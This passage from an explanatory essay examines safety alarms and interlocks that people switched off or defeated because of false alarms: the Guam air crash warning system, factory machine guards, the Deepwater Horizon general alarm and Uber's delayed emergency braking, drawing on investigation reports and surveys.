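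The radar controller told the crew that the glideslope was unusable, but the captain still seemed confused about it. He had said earlier that he was sleepy. He may also have thought that his instruments showed the distance to the airport, when they showed the distance to the beacon on the hill. He took the aircraft below both minimum altitudes, and neither of the other two crew members objected.

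| Time | Seconds before impact | Feet above sea level | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:40:42 | 104 | about 2,200 | Radar controller tells the crew to contact the airport tower |
| 01:41:22 | 64 | 1,700 | The inhibited system would have alerted the radar controller |
| 01:41:42 | 44 | 1,400 | Cockpit voice calls out 1,000 feet above the ground |
| 01:42:00 | 26 | about 1,100 | Cockpit voice calls out 500 feet above the ground |
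| 01:42:14 | 12 | 840 | Cockpit voice calls out "minimums" |
| 01:42:20 | 6 | about 700 | First officer calls for the landing to be abandoned; a separate warning appears on the radar controller's other display |
| 01:42:26 | 0 | 660 | Impact |

The voice in the cockpit came from the aircraft's own ground proximity warning system, which was working and measured the height above the ground directly below. The flight engineer sounded astonished when it called out 500 feet, but the crew continued the landing checklist. Nine seconds before impact, it warned that they were descending too fast, and the first officer said the rate was okay. The NTSB calculated that if the captain had started to climb at the "minimums" call, the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet.

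### What an alert could have done

After the accident, FAA staff and NTSB investigators ran a simulation using the settings originally intended for Guam. It showed that the system would have given the radar controller a visible and an audible alert at 01:41:22, 64 seconds before impact, when the aircraft was 300 feet below the minimum for that part of the approach.

He could no longer speak to the crew, because they had changed to the tower's radio frequency. He would have had to call the tower controller and ask for the crew to be warned. The tower had no working radar display of its own, because the FAA had not yet certified the two that had arrived in February 1997. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough for both calls and for the crew to avoid the hill.

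The recorded times support this. To have the 450-foot margin, the captain needed to start climbing 12 seconds before impact, which left 52 seconds for the warning to reach him and for him to respond. The radar controller was on the phone to another centre when the alert would have sounded, and the call ended eight seconds later. Even if he had finished the call before passing on the warning, 44 seconds would have remained. The tower controller was handling no other aircraft.

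It is less certain that the people involved would have used the time. FAA rules required the radar controller to keep watching flight 801 after he passed it to the tower, but he did not. He said he was busy with other duties, but the recordings show no activity from 21 seconds before the crash until well over a minute after it. The terminal radar display just to his right would have shown the aircraft far too low. His other display, for aircraft en route, had a simpler warning system that the FAA had not switched off. That system used one fixed altitude for the whole approach, so its silent alert came only six seconds before impact. The alert stayed on the screen for at least 23 seconds after the crash, but he did not notice it.

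A controller who is not looking at a screen can miss a silent alert on it but may still hear an audible one. The missed alert may also have delayed the rescue. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000), a letter to the governor of Guam, notes that airport staff responsible for calling the emergency services did not learn of the accident for about 16 minutes, and that closer monitoring might have shortened or eliminated this delay. At least one passenger who survived the impact might have lived if medical help had come sooner.

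Controllers can also miss a warning that has an audible alarm. When a small aircraft crashed at Brandywine, Maryland, in October 1996, the warning system had generated four alerts at the radar facility responsible for the aircraft, but the two controllers handling it did not recall seeing or hearing any. Staff at the facility had muffled the alarm. An NTSB investigator found the room's only speaker for these alerts covered with heavy paper, apparently held on with masking tape.

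The main weakness in the argument that an active system would have saved flight 801 is that the simulation used the original settings, which had produced the nuisance alerts. If the FAA had left the system alone, the controller would have heard thousands of false alerts by August 1997, and he might have ignored the one for flight 801 or taken longer to check it. The study of conflict alerts described earlier found no such effect among American controllers, but about half of the alerts in that study were true, and the share at Guam must have been far lower. The NTSB also assumed that controllers would monitor the system vigilantly, as they were supposed to under the rules, but this controller was hardly vigilant that night.

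It seems less likely that the captain would have ignored the tower, as he had ignored the cockpit callouts. The crew may have mistaken the callouts for a routine part of the landing, but a controller's warning that the aircraft was too low would have been hard to mistake in that way. It would also have reached two other crew members, who proposed abandoning the landing once they realised they could not see the runway.

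### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief the crew adequately on the approach and fly it properly, and the first officer's and flight engineer's failure to monitor and cross-check him. The captain's fatigue and Korean Air's inadequate training contributed to those failures. The FAA also contributed to the accident by intentionally inhibiting the warning system and failing to manage it adequately.

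Switching off the alarm was therefore a secondary factor in the crash. It did not make the aircraft descend, and a well-flown approach would have ended safely without the alert. But the evidence for a causal role is stronger than at Chernobyl, where the investigators withdrew their statement that the blocked trip would have saved the reactor. At Guam the official investigators tested what the missing alert would have done and named its absence as a contributing factor. They found that the alert would "likely" have reached the controller and that there was enough time to act on it, but they did not claim that the accident would certainly have been avoided. Given the doubts about how the controller would have responded, "contributed" seems about right.

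### What the FAA changed

The FAA restored the Guam system to full operation on 23 August 1997, 17 days after the crash, ending a "temporary" measure that had lasted two and a half years. It adjusted the monitoring software's settings to reduce false alerts and left no area inhibited. The NTSB did not list the settings that changed, but its account of the Dulles crash describes one kind. The system there gave an alert only after two radar readings below the limit, or three predicted ones, so a single wrong reading would not set it off. Such a setting can also prevent a valid alert. The aircraft at Dulles produced only one reading below the limit before it crashed, and the system gave no alert. Guam still had 18 nuisance alerts a day, which were evidently tolerable enough for the system to stay on, and the FAA was still working to reduce them.

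The agency also ordered nationwide tests of the warning system. It reported that all but two of the 192 systems in service were working properly, and that it had corrected those two. Another system, at Aspen in the Colorado mountains, was out of service because it gave so many false alerts, but the FAA had told pilots about that outage.

A closer review of ten control towers found problems that a test of whether the software ran would not reveal. Controllers and technicians knew little about how the system worked and disagreed about who could change its settings. At one tower and one radar facility, staff had mistakenly entered heights above the ground where the software expected heights above sea level, which set the warning altitudes hundreds of feet too low. In response, the FAA planned to control software changes centrally and to use test flights to check the warning when a new radar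 entered service and periodically afterwards.

Getting an audible alert into the Guam tower took longer. The NTSB had asked for such alarms in towers of this kind in 1995, and the FAA had repeatedly postponed the date. In September 1999 an FAA representative said the Guam tower was now receiving them, but two weeks later this turned out to be wrong. The equipment was in place, but the alarm sounded in the tower only if the radar centre electronically transferred responsibility for the aircraft, which it never did. On 24 October 1999 the FAA reconfigured the system so that the alarm would sound in the tower and the radar centre at the same time.

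On the FAA's next generation of radar displays, controllers would be able to silence an individual nuisance alert by pressing a key, but the alert would stay on the screen until the aircraft was no longer too low. They could still inhibit alerts for a particular aircraft or workstation, and the system would record each time they did. The NTSB had asked for the muting and the recording in April 1997, after the Brandywine crash, and it argued in 1998 that controllers should not be able to inhibit the warning permanently.

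## Factory machines: guards and interlocks defeated by the people they protect

Two surveys by Germany's statutory accident insurers, which also inspect the firms they insure, suggest that disabling guards on factory machines is common. Their estimates come from ordinary workplaces. Investigators examined the disabled protections at Chernobyl and Guam because a disaster had followed, so those cases cannot show how often people disable a safety stop and nothing happens. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) covers metalworking firms. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (DGUV, 2024) reports a survey of all industries from 2020–2022. DGUV is the insurers' umbrella organisation, and its predecessor for industry, HVBG, published the first study.

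### How a guard interlock works

A computer-controlled lathe or milling machine usually works inside a closed cabin with a door and a window. The door keeps hands away from the moving parts and catches metal chips and fragments of broken tools. A switch on the frame detects a matching part on the door, called the actuator. In one common design, the actuator is a metal tongue that slides into the switch as the door closes.

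*Safety of machinery* (ISO 14119, 2024), the international standard on guard interlocks, defines an interlocking guard as one that keeps dangerous movements from starting until it is closed and triggers a stop command if it is opened while they are running. Some guards also stay locked until the danger has passed, for example until a heavy spindle has stopped turning.

The switch detects only the tongue. If a worker unscrews the tongue from the door and leaves it in the switch, the control system registers a closed door and the machine will run with the door open. A spare tongue has the same effect. The standard calls this kind of bypass *defeat*, and its definition covers any bypass a person could foreseeably carry out by hand or with easily obtained objects, such as coins, keys, adhesive tape, wire, screwdrivers and spare actuators.

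### How common it is

The first study had two parts. For the first, 940 people filled in a short questionnaire in 2004, many of them at the insurers' training centres. About 65% were inspectors or workplace safety specialists, and the rest were course participants from production or management. They estimated that almost 37% of the protective devices on machines were permanently or temporarily defeated. The safety specialists employed by firms estimated just under a third. The respondents also thought that about a third of firms tolerated defeating the devices, and they blamed it for almost a quarter of accidents.

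These figures are opinions, and the last one is especially hard to check because the insurers' accident statistics had no category for defeated guards. The 2006 report refers to a quarter of all workplace accidents, but *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (DGUV, 2021) gives experts' estimate as a good quarter of accidents on machines, which is more plausible. Other figures in the 2006 report allow a rough comparison. Of about 677,000 non-fatal machine accidents in the late 1990s, 41% happened while someone was operating or controlling the machine, and the researchers expected to find the accidents due to defeating among these. If defeating caused a quarter of all machine accidents, it would have to account for about 60% of that group. This seems high, perhaps because inspectors see the aftermath of serious accidents and best remember the ones with a defeated guard.

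For the second part, inspectors filled in a longer questionnaire when they found a defeated guard on a routine visit or when an employee pointed one out. This produced 202 confirmed cases. These cannot be used to estimate the overall rate, because the inspectors did not count the machines whose guards had not been defeated. The inspectors also probably missed software changes more often than a tongue sticking out of a switch. But the cases do show what workers did and why. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near accidents on these machines, although the defeated guard was not necessarily the cause of each one.

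For the 2020–2022 survey, the insurers' research institute recruited 839 people, mostly safety professionals, through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. Respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines: 17.2% temporarily, for a particular task, and 10% permanently.

This is lower than the first survey's 37%, but that figure is a share of devices in metalworking, and this one is a share of machines in all industries. For woodworking and metalworking, the second survey's estimate was 39.6% of machines. A machine often has several guards and counts as defeated if only one of them is, so the share of devices defeated could still be below 37%. We therefore can't tell from the two surveys whether the rate has changed. In the second survey, 57.3% of respondents said there was less defeating than ten years earlier, and 18.5% said there was more.

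### Why workers do it

The workers' reasons were mostly about stops that worked as intended. With the door open, the machine could have injured someone, so it did not run or ran only very slowly, but the workers needed it to run anyway. A door switch can also cause false stops, for example if it is worn and no longer detects that the door is closed.

In the later survey, the tasks respondents named most often were troubleshooting and clearing faults (63.3%), setting up and adjusting the machine (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). All of these can require someone to watch the machine closely as it moves, to see where a part jams or whether a tool is in the right position. Speed is the other main reason. In the 2004 questionnaire, 43% of the reasons people gave concerned saving time, time pressure or producing more. When inspectors asked about the benefit of defeating the safeguards on the 202 machines,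 about a quarter of the answers mentioned faster or more productive work, and a similar share mentioned a better view of the work.

Many of the workers had no safe way to do the job. Workers had defeated the guard for automatic operation on 100 of the 202 machines, and 60 of those machines had no safe arrangement for the manual work still needed. Of the 82 machines with guards defeated for special modes such as set-up, 63 had no safe arrangement either.

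The decision rule in the first section includes only the nuisance from false stops. On these machines correct stops are a nuisance too, so workers would have a reason to defeat even a switch that never made a mistake. Cutting the false-positive rate is the obvious remedy for a smoke alarm that reacts to cooking, but it would not help a worker who has to see the cutter.

Some of these stops are arguably not correct, though, because the switch detects an open door rather than a hand near the cutter. A worker watching from a step back may be in little danger of being cut, but chips can still fly out. Light barriers stop the machine only when someone reaches or steps into the danger zone, and people seem to defeat them less often. In the later survey, 14.9% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated light barriers and similar devices, compared with 45.4% for movable guards.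 However, a light barrier can't stop a flying fragment, so it can't replace every door.

Defeating a guard is also easy. On the 202 machines it took about 12 minutes on average, and in three-quarters of cases workers needed no specially made or purchased tool or key. They could quickly undo about 90% of the changes, but in 69% of cases, after defeating a guard for one kind of task, they left it defeated during automatic operation.

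A worker who disables a guard is usually the person it protects, like a householder who takes the battery out of a smoke alarm, so indifference to other people's safety explains little. Many workers saw little danger. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators rated the added danger at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. Only 7% of operators felt unsafe. DGUV's explanation was that people who have often worked at an open machine without injury come to believe that nothing will ever happen. The researchers took the experts' ratings as roughly correct without measuring the risk itself, but 27 accidents on 202 machines suggest that the operators underestimated the danger.

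Managers often knew that safeguards had been defeated. Firms tolerated it in nearly 60% of the 202 cases, and in about 14% they or the operators' colleagues expected it. In the later survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard, and 16.9% could rule it out. Where superiors tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and were about twice as likely to report an accident (36.8% against 17.9%). DGUV attributes this to the influence of managers, which is plausible, but respondents who know their workplace well are also more likely to have heard about the defeated guards, the manager's knowledge and the accident.

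Some manufacturers helped firms defeat the guards. In 19 of the 202 cases, the manufacturer's fitters had shown the firm how to do it, and in ten cases the machine came with the means, such as a code or a key. Makers of door switches admitted privately that they sold far more actuators than switches.

### Assessing the incentive

IFA, DGUV's institute for occupational safety, has a method for judging in advance whether workers will have a reason to defeat a guard. According to DGUV, ISO 14119 uses the same procedure. People who know how to operate the machine should carry it out, and they can do so during design, before delivery or when the machine is already in use. Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster from a company that sells safety switches, shows the table from the standard. For each guard, the assessor takes these steps:

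1. List the tasks, such as test runs, setting up, machining, removing chips, changing the workpiece, troubleshooting and measuring.
2. For each task, note the operating mode and whether that mode permits the task.
3. Note whether the task is possible without defeating the guard.
4. Score what the worker would gain by defeating it, with 0 for nothing, + for a minor benefit and ++ for a substantial one. There are separate columns for speed, convenience, precision, visibility, physical effort, interruptions and several other benefits.

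Even the slightest advantage from defeating a guard or interlock is a sign of an incentive to do so, according to DGUV's *Neue App* (2019), a notice about IFA's app for assessing such incentives.

DGUV's 2006 report gives the example of a firm that used a milling machine built in 2001 to finish large, one-off moulds to an accuracy of a hundredth of a millimetre. Before each job, the operator had to steer the cutter by hand to a starting point inside a recess in the mould, but could not see well enough through the window to do this. With the door open, set-up mode limited the spindle to 50 revolutions per minute, but the cutter had to turn at 5,000 or more to survive contact with the metal. The firm therefore left an actuator permanently in the door switch so that the cutter could run at that speed with the door open.

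The facts in the table below come from the report, while the scores are an illustration.

| | Finding the starting point | Machining the mould |
|---|---|---|
| Operating mode | Set-up | Automatic |
| Does the mode permit the task? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it possible without defeating the guard? | No | Yes |
| Faster work | ++ | 0 |
| Higher precision | ++ | 0 |
| Better visibility | ++ | 0 |
| Less physical effort | 0 | 0 |

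The "No" in the first column matters most, because it means that the operator cannot do the job as the designer intended. The firm could have used probes to locate the edges, but that would have required a new program for each mould and might not have been accurate enough, which explains the scores for speed and precision. The second column shows no benefit from defeating the interlock, since the machining can run with the door closed. But to solve a problem at the start of the job, the firm kept an actuator in the switch throughout, so nothing stopped the machine if someone opened the door during the about five hours each mould took.

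DGUV suggested an extra operating mode in which the machine moves with the door open, but only at limited speed and while the operator holds down an enabling switch. The speed limit would have to be at least 5,000 revolutions per minute to solve this problem. The safety standard for such machines already allowed a mode of this kind, but this machine needed a different control system for it, which the firm should have ordered at the outset. The firm preferred a mode called process observation, which needed no enabling switch. DGUV considered this acceptable only if nothing else would work, because it had found that workers given such a mode often ended up using it for everything, which came close to defeating the guard with official permission.

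Sometimes the operator can't use an enabling switch. When a lathe operator smooths a spinning workpiece with an emery board, the lathe has to turn at more than 1,000 revolutions per minute with the door open, and the operator needs both hands for the board. DGUV thought that restricting the machine's other movements and adding workplace rules could make this safe enough, but the relevant standard allowed only 50 revolutions per minute.

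### What the standard and EU law require

If the assessment reveals an incentive, the designer should first try to remove or reduce it by changing the design or adding an operating mode. The standard's measures for making defeat harder apply to incentives that remain. Manufacturers can weld or glue the switch and actuator in place, or mount the switch where it is hidden or out of reach. They can also use a coded actuator, which works only with a matching switch. ISO classes the coding as high if there are more than 1,000 variations, which makes it unlikely that a spare actuator from another machine will work.

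The control system can also check for signs that someone has defeated the interlock. A worker normally has to open the door to change a workpiece, so if the switch registers no door opening between jobs, someone has probably left an actuator in the switch. The control system can then stop the machine.

The 2006 report says that removing the incentive to defeat a guard should come before adding obstacles, because as long as a machine is usable only with its guard defeated, people will probably just find another way to defeat it.

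Manufacturers in the EU also have a legal duty to anticipate this behaviour. The Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which applies from January 2027, requires them to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use when they assess risks and design a machine. This means use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Guards must also not be easy to bypass. Given these two surveys, a manufacturer could hardly claim that nobody could have predicted a worker defeating a guard that blocks necessary work.

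The Machinery Directive, which the Regulation replaces, already contained similar duties, but they did not prevent the problem. Of the 202 machines with defeated safeguards, 58% dated from 1995 or later, when the Directive became binding. DGUV suspected that manufacturers who were unsure how to comply had enclosed their machines so thoroughly that workers could not use them properly. That may be true, but the study did not record how many machines of each age the firms had, so it can't show that workers defeated safeguards more often on newer ones.

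## Deepwater Horizon, 2010: a general alarm set not to sound by itself

On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 of the 126 people on board. Three months later Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the general alarm, which warned everyone on board, was set not to sound automatically. He said this was to keep false alarms from waking people at night. Gas alarms still reached the officers on the bridge before the first explosion, but the officers did not sound the general alarm until after it. Some news reports mistakenly took Williams's testimony to mean that the rig's alarms were off.

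BP had leased the rig from its owner, Transocean, to drill the Macondo well. The crew were preparing to leave the well when they lost control of it. This led to a blowout, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Executive Summary* (2016) defines as an uncontrolled release of oil and gas. The blowout preventer, a device on the seabed that should have sealed the well, failed, so oil and gas kept feeding the fire until the rig sank two days later. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion* (2011), the first volume of a joint federal investigation, covers the alarms, the explosions and the evacuation, while the second volume covers the well.

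### From the gas detector to the general alarm

The rig had detectors for flammable gas, toxic gas and fire. When one went off, it set off a light and a sound on the bridge, in the engine control room and at the driller's work station. Someone there acknowledged the alarm and could send a person to investigate. The officers on the bridge could also monitor the drilling, power supply and machinery on the same computer network, according to the National Academies.

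Sounding the general alarm was a separate step. The alarm used gongs and electronic horns in the living quarters, and air horns and flashing beacons in noisy areas such as the engine rooms and the drill floor. The rig's procedure required the officer on watch to sound it once two or more gas detectors had gone off.

The last step was the emergency shutdown, a set of push buttons that could stop the ventilation, the electrical equipment and the engines. Running engines can ignite gas, so the air intakes of the engine rooms had gas detectors. These detectors only raised an alarm on the bridge, and someone then had to decide whether to press the buttons.

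The rig's computer system linked each detector to a list of automatic effects, such as closing fire doors, stopping fans and sounding the general alarm. A former crew member explained the system's "inhibited" setting in an online discussion, *Deepwater Horizon alarms were switched off 'to help workers sleep'*. He said the crew usually inhibited only the general alarm, and the detectors still set off an alarm on the bridge. The Coast Guard instead wrote that the crew inhibited a number of individual detectors, so that gas would show on the control panel "but no alarm would sound". The maritime news site gCaptain objected in its *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* that those detectors worked as designed and only did not trigger the general alarm.

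By either account, people asleep in their cabins would hear no alarm until someone on watch sounded it. At Guam, the inhibition kept the warning even from the controllers.

### Williams's testimony

Williams testified to the investigators near New Orleans on 23 July 2010. WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reports that he had seen the setting on a computer monitor and asked about it in 2009. A Reuters report by Chris Baltimore quoted him as saying that they did not want people "woke up at three o'clock in the morning from false alarms". Reuters identified "they" as the rig's managers, while WBUR said it was the company. Neither report named anyone who gave the order.

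The alarm had been inhibited for a year before the explosion, according to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010), and Williams had complained about it repeatedly during the last six months. He took over the job only in 2009 and found the system a "wreck", so the practice may have begun before he arrived.

The explosions injured Williams, and he sued Transocean nine days later, so he was not a neutral witness. But the Coast Guard accepted his statement that inhibiting the alarm was standard practice, and the former crew member confirmed it while defending the rig. The crew member also gave the best account of the nuisance, saying that without the inhibition, false alarms would have woken the whole crew several times a day. The causes included burnt popcorn, steam from showers, dust, summer heat in the engine rooms, and workers hitting a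 detector with a pressure washer. If three alarms a day had each kept 50 people awake for half an hour, the crew would have lost a total of 75 hours of sleep a day.

As with a household smoke alarm, the people a false alarm would have woken on the rig were also the people the alarm protected. But it is not known who chose the setting, and if it was a manager on shore, that person would have suffered much less of the harm.

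### The bypass in the drill shack

Williams also described a protection that the crew had bypassed completely. The drill shack, a cabin on the drill floor, contained a control panel for the blowout preventer. Ordinary electrical equipment can ignite gas, so the panel's enclosure held clean air at a higher pressure than outside to keep gas out. If the pressure fell, the panel's power shut off automatically.

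Opening the panel's doors also let the pressure fall, and someone then had to clear the fault and restart the panel. According to the Coast Guard, the crew left the protection permanently bypassed to avoid these unnecessary shutdowns. Williams testified that his supervisor, Mark Hay, told him it had been bypassed for five years and that the whole fleet ran that way. Fox News reported that Hay had reprimanded Williams for interfering with it.

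These were false stops in the usual sense, since an open door is harmless when there is no gas around. They also had a safety cost of their own, because each one cut the power to a panel that the drillers might need to close the well. (There was another panel on the bridge.)

The bypass may have contributed to the explosion on 20 April, but the Coast Guard could not establish what ignited the gas. It thought that gas could have entered the drill shack if people kept going in and out, and could then have reached the live panel. It concluded only that the first explosion was on the drill floor, in or near the equipment that separated gas from drilling mud. The crew had not bypassed a similar protection in a neighbouring cabin. A technician there smelled gas, and then his lights and monitors went out. He attributed the outage to gas entering the cabin.

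### The case for leaving the alarm to a person

Transocean replied on the day of the testimony that the setting was neither an oversight nor a matter of convenience. In the statement reported by Fox News, the company said the rig had hundreds of fire and gas alarms, all tested, in good condition and "not bypassed". It said the crew monitored them from the bridge, where a person sounded the general alarm when conditions required it. Transocean added that too many false alarms can be a safety risk. It also cited a report from the week before the explosion that found the fire detection and suppression systems in good condition.

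That report was probably the April 2010 audit by ModuSpec, a firm hired by Transocean. The Coast Guard reached a less favourable conclusion from that month's audit, which had found corroded firefighting pipes and seized valves. An audit for BP in September 2009 had found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order. The alarm panel in the drill shack showed faults that made the system inoperable, and the two drillers on duty did not know about them. Nobody on the rig could explain which alarms were overridden or why. The crew may have repaired the detectors by April. The Coast Guard's summary states that some detectors were bypassed or inoperable at the time of the explosions, but its conclusions say only that they may have been.

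Williams's main complaint was about what happened after a detector went off, so the condition of the detectors does not answer it. Konrad (2010), who had worked on ships for many years, answered it more directly in *Critical Alarms*, arguing that shipowners had introduced automatic responses so they could run large ships with very few people. Deepwater Horizon had two people on watch on the bridge and others monitoring alarms in the engine control room and on the drill floor. They could check an alarm before waking everyone. Automatic action can also be dangerous. A system that shuts down the engines in a storm leaves a vessel helpless, and an automatic watertight door can crush someone walking through it.

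This argument works well for everyday alarms, such as those set off by burnt popcorn, but in a real emergency many alarms are likely to go off at once. Konrad conceded that the watchkeepers had been overwhelmed, and that an automatic system would have acted faster and "might" have averted the crisis. He also described a 2008 fire that engulfed an engine room on another Transocean vessel, where the crew had inhibited the alarms and no engineer was on watch.

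A general alarm can give the watch time to respond before it wakes everyone. The former crew member in *Deepwater Horizon alarms were switched off 'to help workers sleep'* had also worked on Transocean's Deepwater Millennium, where the general alarm sounded automatically if nobody acknowledged a detector's alarm within two minutes. The crew there usually had no reason to inhibit anything, though the ship's system was simpler and false alarms were rare.

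### On the bridge at 21:50

The two people on watch were dynamic positioning officers, who kept the floating rig in place above the well. The senior officer and the captain were showing the bridge to four visiting managers from BP and Transocean, who were trying out a simulator.

The drilling crew saw abnormal pressures in the well from about 21:00. Most of the events that followed on the bridge happened at about 21:50, according to the Coast Guard, which gives their order but not their exact times.

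| Event | Response on the bridge |
|---|---|
| The rig jolts, and gas alarms come in from the drill floor and the shaker house, where machines clean the drilling mud | The senior officer turns a camera towards the area and sees mud pouring onto the drill floor |
| The drill floor phones to report a "well control situation" | The other officer calls this out |
| First explosion | The senior officer sees flames on the camera |
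| More gas alarms come in from the shaker house | The senior officer phones the shaker house, but nobody answers |
| The engine control room phones to ask what is happening | The other officer does not mention the gas alarms or advise stopping the engines |
| Second, more violent explosion, and loss of main power | The other officer sounds the general alarm while the senior officer announces that this is not a drill |
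| 21:56 | The other officer sends a distress signal |

(In another passage, the Coast Guard places the call from the engine control room before the first explosion.)

Between the first gas alarms and the first explosion, the officers moved a camera and took a phone call, which suggests that at most a minute or two passed. They had acknowledged several gas alarms before the explosion, so under the rig's procedure the general alarm should already have sounded. When investigators asked one of the officers why she had not sounded it after the first alarms, she said, "It was a lot to take in. There was a lot going on."

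The Coast Guard thought the number of alarms had probably overwhelmed the two officers, and suggested that the visitors' presence may have contributed to the failure. It listed the late general alarm as a breach of procedure by the crew. It also criticised Transocean for allowing the crew to inhibit alarms, which it said put "crew convenience ahead of emergency preparedness".

It is less clear what would have happened without the inhibition. Williams thought a fully working system would probably have sounded an alarm before the explosion, WBUR reported. That is likely if gas readings from two detectors would have triggered the general alarm immediately. But the former crew member said that some sensors on Deepwater Horizon, too, would set off the alarm only if nobody acknowledged their signal within two minutes. If the flammable gas detectors worked this way, the general alarm would not have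 sounded even without the inhibition, because the officers were acknowledging the signals.

### Whether an earlier alarm would have saved the 11

In its conclusions on the explosions and the evacuation, the Coast Guard did not say that an earlier general alarm would have saved any of the 11 people who died. Investigators knew where colleagues had last seen each person, but they could not establish the causes of death because rescuers never found the bodies.

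Four of the victims were on the drill floor. They knew about the blowout without an alarm, since the call to the bridge came from there. The alarm would probably not have made them leave, because according to the senior officer, the drilling crew nearly always gathered on the drill floor during emergency drills. A fifth victim was a crane operator, last seen near the rig's starboard crane.

An alarm might have given new information to the other six, two of whom were in the shaker house and four in the mud pump room. One witness said the gas alarms for both areas went off before the explosions. The senior officer did not warn the men in the mud pump room because he did not know anyone was working there. He had spoken to one of them shortly before but had not asked where the job was, and the bridge did not keep the log of work in progress. The Coast Guard concluded that he would probably have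 called them if he had known.

The general alarm would have reached these four men even if no one knew where they were, because the mud pump room had its own air horn and beacon. They are therefore the strongest example of people an earlier alarm could have helped. However, they would have had perhaps a minute to understand it, stop work and get far enough away. Some might have survived, but there is no evidence that they would have had enough time.

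The alarm was inhibited so that people in the living quarters could sleep, and nobody died there. Ten of the 16 people injured were in or near the quarters, but an earlier alarm might not have made them safer. The galley was a backup assembly point, and a crane operator who went there after the explosions found it completely collapsed. One survivor remembered an announcement telling people to go to the backup assembly points and stay inside. The same instruction a minute earlier could have put more people in the galley when the blast hit.

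### The engines that nobody stopped

The emergency shutdown may have mattered more than the general alarm. The second explosion, in or near one of the engine rooms, cut off the main power, which also stopped the fire pumps. The Coast Guard found that shutting down the engines as soon as the detectors picked up gas might have prevented or delayed the explosions in that area. The officer who took the calls had the shutdown buttons within reach, but nobody had trained her to use them in response to gas alarms, and she knew of no procedure that required it.

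The former crew member insisted that the shutdowns still worked automatically and that only the general alarm was inhibited. But the Coast Guard found that gas detection did not stop the engines automatically. It based that finding on the rig's cause-and-effect matrix, which the former crew member had hoped investigators would consult. The engines were also evidently still running just before the explosions, because survivors heard them speed up, possibly from drawing in gas.

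An automatic shutdown would have had a serious drawback, however, because the engines powered the thrusters that held the rig in place. Without them, the rig could have drifted and damaged the pipe connecting it to the well, so a false alarm could have done far more harm than waking the crew. The international code for such rigs did not specify whether gas detectors should only raise an alarm or also shut down equipment. The Coast Guard recommended that the code specify which shutdowns should be automatic when detectors find gas in a vital area, and which a person should decide on.

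## Uber, 2018: a one-second delay before emergency braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the person in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone. The delay alone probably made little difference. The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which might well have prevented the crash, but Uber had switched it off for reasons unrelated to false alarms.

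The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's self-driving division had fitted a 2017 Volvo XC90 with its own cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and computers that drove the car on routes Uber had mapped in advance. An employee, called the operator, supervised from the driver's seat. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

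### Two decisions that press reports merged

Volvo's City Safety system warns the driver of a likely collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist and brakes if the driver does not respond. Volvo let Uber set the system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies gave the NTSB the same two technical reasons for this. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to rank two commands if both systems tried to brake at once.

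Uber bypassed Volvo's system completely and built the one-second delay, which it called *action suppression*, into its own software. Uber said it added the delay because the software might detect a danger that did not exist and make the car brake or swerve violently.

Press reports often conflated the two decisions, partly because the NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018 described them only briefly. The Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted its statement that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The newspaper then added that Uber had disabled the Volvo system, so readers could easily assume that both decisions had the same motive. Streetsblog California (2019) stated that Uber had disabled Volvo's braking to prevent stop-and-go driving, but the NTSB's final report gives only the two technical reasons for disabling it.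 IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* distinguished the decisions but wrongly reported that the software alerted the operator during the second when braking was suppressed. The alert came only after that second had passed.

### How action suppression worked

Uber limited its software's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), which takes about 16 mph off a car's speed every second. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Deceleration could rise by only 5 m/s² each second, so going from no braking to the maximum took 1.4 seconds.

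An emergency, as Uber defined it, was a situation in which avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit. The software then followed these steps:

1. It held back braking for one second, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. It did not alert the operator.
2. If the operator had not taken over and the danger remained, it calculated whether braking within the limits could still prevent the collision.
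3. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed.
4. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

Under these rules, the software would hardly ever brake hard for a real obstacle in an emergency. The delay began only when braking within the limits was already insufficient. A second later, a car travelling at 43 mph would be about 19 metres closer, and the same braking would be even less likely to work. The software would therefore reach step 3 only if the danger had eased during that second, for example because a pedestrian had stepped back or the first reading had been wrong.

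Uber had reason to worry about false alarms, because braking suddenly in traffic can cause a crash and injure someone. The NTSB does not say how often Uber's cars detected dangers that did not exist, but it lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, from September 2016 to March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Needless braking could have caused some of these, but the NTSB does not say so, and drivers also hit cars that are stopped or braking for good reason. The figures also don't show whether action suppression reduced such crashes, because the NTSB does not say when Uber introduced it.

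### The last 5.6 seconds

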